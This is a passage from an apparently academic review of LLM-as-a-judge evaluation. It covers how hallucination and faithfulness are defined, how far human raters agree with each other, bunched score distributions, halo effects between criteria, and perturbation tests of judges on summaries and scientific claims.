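Many researchers call both faults hallucinations. In the older terminology, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) follows, an *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source and an *extrinsic* one adds something that nobody can verify from it. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, changed both definitions. For them, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one either contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*,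 have a separate category for statements that need outside knowledge. Under these schemes, the true addition "Curie won two Nobel Prizes" gets five different labels:

| Scheme | Label for the true addition |
|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Hallucination* | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Bao and colleagues | Benign hallucination, if readers would find it acceptable |
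| Ding and colleagues | "Out-Dependent", neither faithful nor unfaithful |
| Valjakka and colleagues, factual-correctness label | Not a hallucination |

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality. If a model's training data ends in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. The distinction is useful for developers, since the remedies differ, but less useful for an outside judge, who usually can't see the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models were trained on it.

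A judge's prompt would be clearer without the word "hallucination", which can mean that a text contradicts the source, adds something the source doesn't support, or says something false. A text can have any one of these faults without the others.

### What counts as support

Asking about support directly still doesn't define "support". Ding and colleagues tried to settle its meaning by labelling 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries. In their definitions, D is the source document, E is knowledge about the world and s is the sentence.

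| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but not explicitly | 13% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | About 3% |
| Fabricated | D doesn't contradict s, and even D and E together don't support it | 12% |
| Out-Dependent | D alone doesn't support s, but D and E together do | 9% |
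| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different labels | Under 1% |

The remaining sentences contained no facts. The definitions have to assume that D and E never conflict, because in standard logic contradictory premises imply everything. If Curie died in Paris according to the source D but in the Alps according to E, D and E together would "support" any sentence. The scheme therefore isn't designed for sources with factual errors.

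One article mentions that Eugene, Oregon, got the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had for 2007. A summary adds that this wasn't the first time. The article implies this without stating it, so the summary's sentence is implicitly supported. Most people would probably accept that inference, but longer chains of inference are more doubtful, and the definition of consistency doesn't limit their length.

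**Background knowledge.** Another article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner gets a green jacket, so they would see a paraphrase, while other readers would see an unsupported claim. Ding and colleagues choose Out-Dependent, because their E includes facts about the world but not the meanings of words. That distinction is unclear here, because "green jacket" could also be considered golfers' term for a Masters title, in which case the article supports the summary by itself.

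**Certainty.** Ding and colleagues instruct judges that a summary may be less certain than its source but not more. Under this rule, "The drug helps" supports "The drug may help", but not the reverse. This is a reasonable rule for caution, but it would also allow a summary to change "The court convicted him" to "The court may have convicted him", which could badly mislead a reader.

The human annotators treated quotations from named sources as reliable, so a summary could state the quoted claims as fact. If an article contains "The driver was drunk, said Inspector Jones", the summary can say that the driver was drunk. A stricter annotator would say the article supports only the claim that Jones said so.

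### Whether separate criteria solve the problem

Disputed cases are common enough to affect results. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were contradicting or fabricated, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so its rate of unfaithful sentences is about 6% or 22%, depending on whether the second group counts. In Bao and colleagues' data, GPT-4o had the fewest summaries with clearly unwanted hallucinations (39%, against 44% for GPT-3.5 Turbo). But when benign and questionable hallucinations were also counted, GPT-3.5 Turbo had fewer affected summaries than GPT-4o (62%, against 66%).

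Annotators agree less about these cases than about clear ones. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists, label summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was:

- 0.748 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels
- 0.679 when benign hallucinations were grouped with consistent summaries
- 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category

These figures measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. The summaries were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

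Ding and colleagues argue that the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" were too vague, and they relabelled some of the same summaries. One summary dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage mentioned only that it was the prize's 46th year. Bao and colleagues' annotators all accepted this as consistent, but Ding and colleagues called it Out-Dependent because a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the year. They don't report an agreement coefficient for their two annotators, so it's unclear whether stricter definitions made people agree more.

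Some of the difficulty came from weak judges rather than from the definition. The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested in 2024 had a balanced accuracy of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84% on the same dataset.

Splitting "consistency" into four criteria is still worthwhile because it settles what the judge should compare. This removes the disagreements that can move a summary from one end of the scale to the other. For faithfulness, the remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as "supported", which affects perhaps a tenth of ordinary summary sentences instead of potentially all of them. Rules on outside knowledge, certainty and quotations can reduce this difficulty further. A rule such as "allow common knowledge" only helps if annotators know whose knowledge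 it means, because readers of a golf magazine and of a general newspaper know different things about the green jacket.

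## Why some aspects are harder to score than others

LLM judges match human ratings better on some aspects than on others. Yang and colleagues collected by hand, from 70 papers, the published comparisons between judges and people for each criterion. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, where the results varied widely.

A vague definition could produce a low correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings, but so could several other things. Correlations also vary widely between studies, which is a reason for caution. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge's scores for 100 answers correlated with a human rater's at 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency. In *SLMJury* (2026), eight small models scored the fluency of SummEval's summaries, and none reached a correlation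 above 0.42. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 medical studies and found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94.

Even the order of difficulty depends on the coefficient. Six of the eight judges in *SLMJury* did best on coherence by rank correlation, but all eight did best on consistency by Cohen's kappa. Most of the older automatic metrics did worst on coherence when Fabbri and colleagues tested them on whole systems instead of single summaries.

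### Agreement by aspect

A low correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores is easier to interpret if we also know how much the people agree with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) calculated both figures for SummEval in *Rating Roulette*, using three open models as judges. *SocialPersona* (2026) reports both for 30 chatbot replies, and *T1-Bench* (2026) reports both for 60 conversations with AI agents.

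| Data | Aspect | Agreement among people (alpha) | Judge against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (Haldar and Hockenmaier) | Consistency | 0.80 | Alpha up to 0.73 |
| SummEval (Haldar and Hockenmaier) | Fluency | 0.59 | Lower, sometimes negative |
| *SocialPersona* | Fluency | 0.79 | Rank correlation 0.76 |
| *T1-Bench* | Coherence | 0.69 | Rank correlation 0.46 |
| *T1-Bench* | Helpfulness | 0.66 | Rank correlation 0.53 |

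The last two columns often use different coefficients, so a gap between them doesn't mean much. Comparing aspects within one dataset is safer.

On SummEval, consistency was easier to score than fluency for both the judges and the experts. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that judges' scores correlate better with people's on the aspects where people agree more. *T1-Bench* gives slight evidence of the opposite, but its 60 conversations are too few to support a strong conclusion.

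The *SocialPersona* result counts more strongly against the idea that fluency is inherently hard to score. Its three annotators agreed more on fluency than on how concrete a reply was (0.71) or how much it covered (0.65). The SummEval experts also agreed less on relevance (0.40) than on fluency.

### Whether raters can count errors

Some aspects may be easier to score because they depend on errors that a rater can point to, while others are a matter of degree. This is the distinction between correctness and goodness in the QCET taxonomy. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a judge matched the human verdict on 99% of texts for sentiment and 73% for fluency, which it scored on a scale. The disagreements about fluency were mostly in the middle of the scale, with a match of 55% for texts that scored 3 and at least 78% at the extremes. These figures are probably too high, because the annotators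 saw the judge's verdicts and marked whether they agreed.

If countable errors made an aspect easier to score, evaluations that ask raters for a count should be the easiest to repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, compiled 26 human evaluations that other teams had repeated with new raters. They measured how much each system's average score varied between runs, as a percentage of the average. They call variation of up to about 10% good and variation above about 30% poor.

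Counts of redundancies and counts of contradicted facts had the two worst scores, 150 and 85. A percentage measure gives rare errors worse scores because a small change is large relative to a small average. That may be why counts of supported facts, which are more common, did much better at 12. One study measured both grammaticality, a correctness criterion, and coherence, a goodness criterion, and their scores were almost equal, at 22 and 21.

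Still, there is little evidence here that counting errors helps. With a list of error types, raters know what to look for, but they also have to find every instance. The translation annotators in the earlier experiment missed many of the spelling mistakes their colleagues had marked.

### Whether the scorer needs outside evidence

Raters can judge fluency from the text alone, but to judge factuality they need some way of checking it. Checking takes effort, and two raters may do it differently. One of the repeated evaluations asked pairs of raters whether definitions of scientific terms contained factual errors, and let them use the internet. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. When a new pair repeated the task, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the differences between the systems almost vanished. With only two raters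 each time, one careless or unusually strict rater could have caused the change.

An aspect can be easier to score even when raters need a source to check it. In SummEval, raters need the article to score consistency but not fluency, yet the experts agreed much better on consistency. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people and the judge both agreed better on image generation, the only task that gave them a target to compare the result with, than on the two open-ended tasks.

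An aspect is probably harder to score when raters don't all have the same evidence. SummEval's raters all read the same article when they judge a summary, which gives them something definite to agree about. Raters who search the web may find different pages or stop searching at different points.

### Scores bunched at the top

Like alpha, a correlation can turn on a few trivial disagreements when the texts barely differ. Here are ten invented fluency ratings from an expert and a judge:

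| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The two raters give identical scores to eight of the ten texts and never differ by more than a point, but the correlation between their scores is −0.11 and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.06. This is because each rater scored a different text slightly lower than the rest.

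If garbled texts replace texts 1 and 2, and the expert and the judge both give the first a 1 and the second a 2, the correlation and alpha both become 0.95. The definition has not changed, and the expert and the judge still match on eight of the ten texts and disagree about texts 9 and 10.

Real evaluations run into the same problem:

- In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people who graded a model's maths answers agreed 70% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was 0.00.
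- In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, the judge gave all 15 model-written solutions the same score on some criteria. A correlation can't even be calculated in that case.

Bunched scores can also reverse the ranking of judges. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a model's score for a SummEval summary was at least as close as one expert's score to the scores of the other experts. Of six models, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12) but the highest result on this measure (62%). GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) but a result of only 48%. The researchers attribute this partly to the imbalance in the scores. Mistral may have given high scores to almost everything, which would usually be close to the experts' scores if most of those were high.

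But bunched scores don't always produce low agreement. Stureborg and colleagues found that people mostly gave SummEval's summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, yet the experts' alpha was highest for consistency. A high average doesn't always mean a low correlation either. In the model-editing study, fluency averaged about 4.4 out of 5 and the correlation was still 0.86.

A judge can also match people poorly because it doesn't bunch its scores as they do. GPT-4 often gave SummEval's summaries low scores for consistency, which Stureborg and colleagues name as one reason for its poor match with people. Four worked examples in the prompt seem to help. On small samples from SummEval, they raised GPT-4o mini's correlation from 0.49 to 0.60, and Calderon and colleagues think this happened because the examples brought the judge's use of the scale closer to the experts'.

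### Raters with different standards

Raters can differ in how strict they are or in what they care about, and the two have different effects. A difference in strictness lowers alpha but hardly affects a correlation. In one of the repeated evaluations, raters scored the readability of questions and answers written for children's stories. The original raters gave three sources average scores of 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08. The new raters were harsher and gave 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14, but the correlation between the two sets of averages was still 0.99.

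Raters agree less when they have different priorities. In SummEval, the average scores of crowd workers and experts barely correlated, and agreement between the two groups (alpha) was at most 0.25 on any aspect.

A judge's prompt can also set a different standard from the one the raters used. Haldar and Hockenmaier told their judges that fluency covers word choice and sentence structure, neither of which SummEval's definition names. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* had already found a similar mismatch in G-Eval's fluency prompt. Some of the poor results for fluency may therefore arise because judges and raters used different definitions, either of which might work well by itself.

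Sometimes raters clearly share a standard. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. If a judge disagreed substantially with these people, the cause would probably be the judge or its prompt rather than differences between the raters.

### How far physicians disagree

Experts also disagree when they score responses. For HealthBench, a large test of how language models answer health questions, physicians decided whether a response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

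Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two verdicts drawn at random would differ only about 35% of the time. Alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with this chance rate, is a little under 0.4.

Differences in physicians' strictness aren't the main cause of their disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the seven most unusual physicians' verdicts changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion also had surprisingly little effect on disagreement. It accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether responses passed, but only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

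Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case, and treat it as a sign that disagreement is specific to cases. But their model has no separate term for how good each response was, so the 81.8% includes the difference between good responses that pass and bad ones that fail. It also includes differences in how physicians read the same response, and any change in a physician's verdict from one day to another.

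Their clearest finding is about missing information:

| Type of question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No marked uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians seem able to agree on how a model should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled. They disagree more when they don't know enough about the patient or about what the patient was asking. A better definition of the criterion wouldn't resolve that disagreement, though a fuller description of the case might. The effect is modest, since these kinds of uncertainty explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

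### What a judge can be expected to match

When two physicians disagree, any verdict the judge gives contradicts one of them. With disagreement in 22.5% of cases, no judge could match more than about 89% of the individual verdicts. A researcher who keeps only one physician's verdict as the correct answer can't distinguish the judge's mistakes from verdicts that match the other physician's.

Correlations have a similar limit. A standard formula from psychological testing, which assumes that scoring errors are random and independent, is

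r_observed = r_true × √(ρ_H × ρ_J)

r_true is the correlation there would be without scoring errors, and ρ_H and ρ_J are the reliabilities of the human scores and the judge's scores, from 0 to 1. If r_true is 0.8, ρ_H is 0.5 and ρ_J is 0.8, the observed correlation is only about 0.51. So if the human scores are noisy, a judge with an observed correlation of 0.5 may be much better than it looks.

Averaging several raters' scores reduces noise, but it can make the judge look better than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the correlation between pairs of the 16 experts averaged 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the average of all 16 experts' scores was much higher. An expert's scores would also correlate better with a group average than with one colleague's scores, so this difference doesn't show that the judge is better than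 an expert.

The test from Calderon and colleagues is fairer. It leaves out each expert in turn and compares how closely the judge and the missing expert match the remaining experts, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance and failed for consistency and fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that experts agreed least on relevance, so a judge could pass without matching them as closely. The experts agreed so well on consistency that a judge could do better on it than on any other aspect and still be a poor replacement for one of them.

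### Telling the causes apart

Correlation alone doesn't show whether a definition is good or bad. A low correlation could come from a bad definition, but also from bunched scores, missing evidence, raters with different priorities or a weak judge. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes automatic metrics that correlated well with SummEval's fluency and consistency scores but failed to detect when every verb had been put into its dictionary form or all the names had been swapped.

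The most useful further measurement would be to have the same people score the same texts twice, some weeks apart, on a sample that includes plenty of bad and middling texts. The judge would score the same sample. Different causes should then leave different patterns:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Agreement is low on ordinary texts but high on the wider sample | Bunched scores |
| People repeat their own scores but differ from one another | Different standards, or different readings of the definition |
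| People don't repeat their own scores | Overlooked errors, or a definition too vague to apply steadily |
| Agreement rises when everyone gets the same evidence | Missing or unequal evidence |
| People agree with themselves and one another, but not with the judge | The judge or its prompt |

The third result would need a follow-up, in which researchers could show the raters the errors that others had marked. If the raters agree that these are errors, they had overlooked them. If they disagree, the definition probably needs revising.

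The wider sample makes every judge look better, so its results should be reported alongside those for ordinary texts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is a good example. Its 300 samples were chosen to cover low, middle and high scores, and the paper warns that this raises the agreement figures. Even so, the correlation between human and judge scores ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, so bunched scores are unlikely to be the whole reason that deference was hard to score.

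Researchers lack data on how often human raters would repeat their own scores. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, and Borgohain and Mariathas put repeat grading first on their list of further work. They cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that existing text-generation benchmarks have no repeat scores from the same rater, so nobody knows how often SummEval's experts would have given the same scores twice.

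## Whether judges keep the aspects apart

A judge may give an inaccurate summary a low score for fluency just because it's a bad summary. Psychologists call this the halo effect: a general impression, or one striking feature, influences the scores for everything else. The halo effect is a failure of sense (c), because the fluency score varies with something other than fluency.

Comparing a judge with human raters one aspect at a time won't reliably detect a halo effect. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language learners' writing, human scores for different aspects correlated strongly with one another and with overall scores. A system could therefore match the human scores for each aspect by measuring only general proficiency. Good texts also tend to be good in several ways, so even a perfect judge's scores for fluency and coherence will often correlate.

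A perturbation test gets around this problem, because the two versions of a text differ in only one respect.

### Two ways to fail

After researchers damage one property of a text, the score for that property should fall and the scores for unrelated properties should stay put. Here are three invented judges, each scoring the same summary for fluency and then for faithfulness:

| Version | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
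|---|---|---|---|
| **Original:** "The library reopens on Monday after six weeks of repairs." | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Bad grammar:** "The library reopen in Monday after six week of repair." | 2, 5 | 2, 3 | 5, 5 |
| **Wrong fact:** "The library reopens on Friday after six weeks of repairs." | 5, 2 | 3, 2 | 5, 5 |

Judge A passes. Judge B detects both kinds of damage, but each kind affects the score for the wrong aspect. Judge C keeps the two aspects apart only because it detects neither kind of damage.

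Chen and colleagues turn the two requirements into a pair of numbers:

S = P[J(x) = J(Tx)], for edits T that shouldn't change the verdict

R = P[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], for edits T that should

A judge's invariance, S, is how often it keeps its verdict after an edit that should not affect it. Its sensitivity, R, is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should. A perfect judge scores 1 on both. Judge C never changes its verdict, so it has an S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Chen and colleagues report S and R separately because both of these useless judges average 0.5.

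Researchers usually measure S with harmless edits, such as new formatting. To test whether a judge keeps aspects apart, they also need edits that make some other aspect worse.

### Eighteen kinds of damage

The most thorough test of this kind is now fairly old. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, started from an oddity in SummEval. GPT-3.5's scores for one aspect sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different aspect better. Its scores for the four aspects were also mostly closer to one another than the experts' were. (Some of that closeness may be an artefact. Each GPT-3.5 score was an average of 20 samples, and averaging removes random variation that would otherwise lower the correlations.)

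To investigate, they arranged 11 aspects in a tree. Overall quality divides into readability, which concerns the text itself, and adequacy, which concerns how well the text matches the source. Readability covers simplicity, coherence and fluency, and fluency includes grammaticality. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness, and faithfulness includes not contradicting the source and not adding to it. Damage to one aspect should lower its score and the score of any broader aspect that contains it. A misspelling, for example, should lower grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not coherence.

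Hu and colleagues then damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways. The texts were news summaries, dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, and GPT-4 had improved or written most of them so that they would start with high scores. GPT-4 also produced 14 of the 18 kinds of damage from ten handwritten examples of each, and simple rules produced the rest. The judge scored every version from 1 to 5, one aspect at a time.

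The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5. Each number is the average drop in a score, in points. Bold marks the scores that the damage was meant to lower.

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | **3.27** | 1.16 | **3.65** | 0.69 |
| Wrong verb forms | **2.43** | 0.98 | **2.97** | 0.56 |
| Needless passives | **0.48** | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
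| Repetition | **0.20** | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Swapped sentences | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Unsupported details | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 | **1.01** |
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | **3.49** |

In one example from the bottom row, the original summary has a man telling his friend that other tablets are better than Apple's, and the damaged version has him saying that Apple is the best brand. The new sentence is no worse as English, yet changes like this lowered fluency scores by 2.80 points on average, more than wrong verb forms did. They also lowered coherence scores by 2.91 points, while swapping sentences, which does disturb a text's order, lowered them by only 0.15.

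GPT-3.5 also deducted slightly more for passives under grammaticality than under fluency, although a passive sentence can be perfectly grammatical.

The kinds of damage weren't equally severe, so comparing 2.91 with 0.15 exaggerates the problem a little. Introducing a conflicting fact could mean rewriting most of a summary, while a swap left every sentence intact. It's fairer to divide the drop in the unrelated score by the drop in the score for the damaged property. For conflicting facts, the drop in fluency was 76% of the drop in non-contradiction (2.80 against 3.68), and for a single added negation it was 41%. For unsupported details, it was only 12% of the drop in the score for not adding to the source. GPT-3.5 separated fluency from additions quite well and from contradictions very badly, which a uniform halo effect wouldn't explain.

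To check whether the damage had its intended effects, forty human annotators compared the damaged and original versions and decided which was better on a given aspect. With detailed definitions, their most common verdict matched the intended effect for 94% of the combinations of damage and aspect. One exception was repetition, which the annotators, like GPT-3.5, mostly ignored, although the definition required them to count it against fluency.

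This check covered only four source texts and established the direction of each effect but not its size. Someone who compares two versions side by side can easily see that only a fact has changed, but might still give the false version a lower fluency score if they read it alone. SummEval's crowd workers seem to have made a similar error when they mistook repetition for inaccuracy.

GPT-4, which Hu and colleagues tested on a fifth of the texts, detected more of the damage than GPT-3.5. The overall quality scores it gave fell by 1.93 points after an added negation and by 0.77 after a deleted sentence, compared with 0.31 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But it was worse at keeping aspects apart, because grammatical errors and contradictions lowered its scores for unrelated aspects even more than they lowered GPT-3.5's. Prometheus, a smaller open model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both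 detecting damage and keeping aspects apart.

### Longer definitions and other remedies

Vague definitions might have caused the confusion, so Hu and colleagues wrote five definitions of each aspect, with different amounts of detail. The table shows what the fluency definitions contained. Its last column shows the share of combinations, across all 11 aspects, in which the human annotators' most common verdict matched the intended effect.

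| Definition | Contents for fluency | Human match |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Whether the text is fluent | 77% |
| Simplified | Grammatical, well-written sentences | 86% |
| Default | Also free of repetition, in common English, with clear meanings | 90% |
| Score list | The default, plus a description of each score from 1 to 5 | 91% |
| Detailed | The default, plus examples such as misspellings and missing words | 94% |

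Fuller definitions clearly helped people, but the definition GPT-3.5 was given hardly affected its scores. The main exceptions were aspects with unusual names, such as "non-hallucination". Hu and colleagues suspect that the model relied mainly on each aspect's name.

More detail in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 a little. The scores that were supposed to fall tended to fall further, and its scores for different aspects became somewhat less alike. But the unwanted drops didn't shrink steadily. Scores still fell after grammatical errors and contradictions when the prompt named no criterion at all, or gave only the word "Aspect". The judge apparently scored texts by a default standard of quality, whatever the instructions were. That may help to explain why, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), verdicts on health advice reversed in less than a third of cases when researchers reversed the criterion.

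Hu and colleagues tried four other remedies:

- telling the judge to rely only on the stated criterion
- having it list the relevant problems and their severity before scoring, as translation annotators do under MQM
- having it check its own evaluation against the criterion and revise it
- giving it the definitions of the other aspects too, so that it could see the boundaries

Some of these remedies helped in some cases, but none consistently made a large difference. The models tested were from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions much better, so the remedies may be worth testing again.

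### Criteria that move together

Researchers can also check whether a judge confuses aspects by analysing scores it has already produced, without damaging any texts. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria.

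For most pairs of criteria, the average rank correlation across the four judges was above 0.93. Some of this correlation is probably genuine, since a model that gives correct answers is likely to give complete ones. But completeness and conciseness should sometimes conflict, and style has little to do with safety. If most of the criteria produce nearly the same ranking, reporting five scores adds very little to reporting one.

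Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the five criterion scores. They call this schematic adherence, and calculate it by fitting a regression:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict as a number from 1 to 5, each f is the score for one criterion, each β is the weight that fits the data best, and ε is what remains unexplained. The share of the variation in verdicts that the formula explains is

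R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the verdict that the formula predicts and ō is the average verdict. (This R² has nothing to do with Chen and colleagues' R.) If a judge's verdicts are 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the formula predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4, the squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8. R² is 0.5, so half the variation is unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, with squares and products of the criterion scores, and kept whichever result was better.

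| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores on individual criteria explained little of its overall verdicts. The model may have partly disregarded those scores, but there are other explanations for some of the gap. The prompt asked judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the request. If a judge sensibly gave safety more weight for a medical question than for a poem, a formula with fixed weights would count the difference as unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" whenever a program couldn't extract an answer from the judge's output, which would weaken the link between criteria and verdict.

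High adherence also wouldn't show that a judge keeps the criteria apart. If a judge formed one general impression and copied it into all six scores, the formula would explain its verdicts perfectly. The correlations between criteria are therefore more relevant to the halo effect than the unexplained variation is.

A better measure compares the correlation between two criteria with the correlation within each of them. Feuer and colleagues include one such measure, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, in a combined index of validity:

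HTMT = r̄ᵢⱼ / √(r̄ᵢᵢ × r̄ⱼⱼ)

The numerator is the average correlation between scores for criterion i and scores for criterion j on different questions. The denominator combines the average correlations among scores for the same criterion. A ratio near 1 means that the judge's fluency scores, for example, correlate about as strongly with its coherence scores as with one another.

The same index includes Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the models under test. Zhu points out that a higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge, because a judge that repeats the same errors can get a higher alpha than one whose errors are random. A judge with a strong halo might therefore score better on alpha but worse on another part of the index.

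Arena-Hard Auto's published rankings don't show this confusion. The benchmark converts verdicts into chess-style ratings, and after that conversion the five criteria explain over 99% of the variation. The rankings look very orderly partly because of the conversion.

### Wider claims and stronger claims

Judges can also miss changes to the property they are grading. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested usually missed such changes in scientific claims. Their sensitivity averaged 0.319 and ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

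The edits made claims go further than their evidence in one of two ways. Take the claim "The drug may help adults with asthma". Changing "adults" to "everyone" makes the claim wider, because it now covers more people. Deleting "may" makes it stronger, because the writer now sounds more certain about the same people. Judges detected the wider claims more often:

| Edit | Type | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
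|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Wider | 0.445 |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Wider | 0.445 |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | Wider | 0.358 |
| Widening the population | Wider | 0.299 |
| Removing a condition | Stronger | 0.379 |
| Adding an intensifier | Stronger | 0.235 |
| Removing a hedge | Stronger | 0.210 |

The overall rates were 0.383 for wider claims and 0.262 for stronger ones. All seven judges had a higher rate for wider claims, though the gap was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. The length of the edits doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the median change in length was almost the same for both types. The judges' slight tendency to give longer sentences better grades would have narrowed the gap.

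Removing a condition fits the pattern poorly. It arguably widens a claim, since "The drug helps" covers more situations than "The drug helps in cold weather", yet judges detected it more often than two of the edits that widened a claim. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different grouping fits their data slightly better, one that separates changes to what a claim explicitly covers from changes to words of certainty or degree. Under either grouping, judges are worst at detecting changes to words such as "may" and "substantially".

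Human annotators agreed with each other about equally well on both types, so the stronger claims weren't simply more ambiguous. However, the test included an edit only if at least two of the three annotators recognised its effect, so the experiment can't measure how often one person working alone would have missed a deleted "may".

### Whether people have less of a halo

Human raters also let their judgment of one aspect affect their scores on others, so a judge that shows this halo effect may be no worse than the people it replaces. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested this by having twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. The average correlation between competencies was 0.64 for the human scores, which is within the judges' range of 0.48 to 0.79.

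But good writers tend to do well on all five competencies, so these figures mix real ability with halo. To separate them, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the rater and the difficulty of the competency. Halo then appears as a correlation between a rater's errors, which are the differences between the scores the rater gave and the predicted scores. If the model predicts 3 for both grammar and argument, and a rater gives 4 for both, the two errors are in the same direction. A rater who does this often has a high correlation between errors.

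A comparison that Sunkavalli had planned in advance suggested that judges had more halo than people, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.15. Unfortunately, it compared the judges' scores for Brazilian essays with human scores for English-language ones. When 11 of the judges scored the same English-language essays as the human raters, on the same traits, the result reversed:

| Essays | Judges, median and range | Two human raters |
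|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

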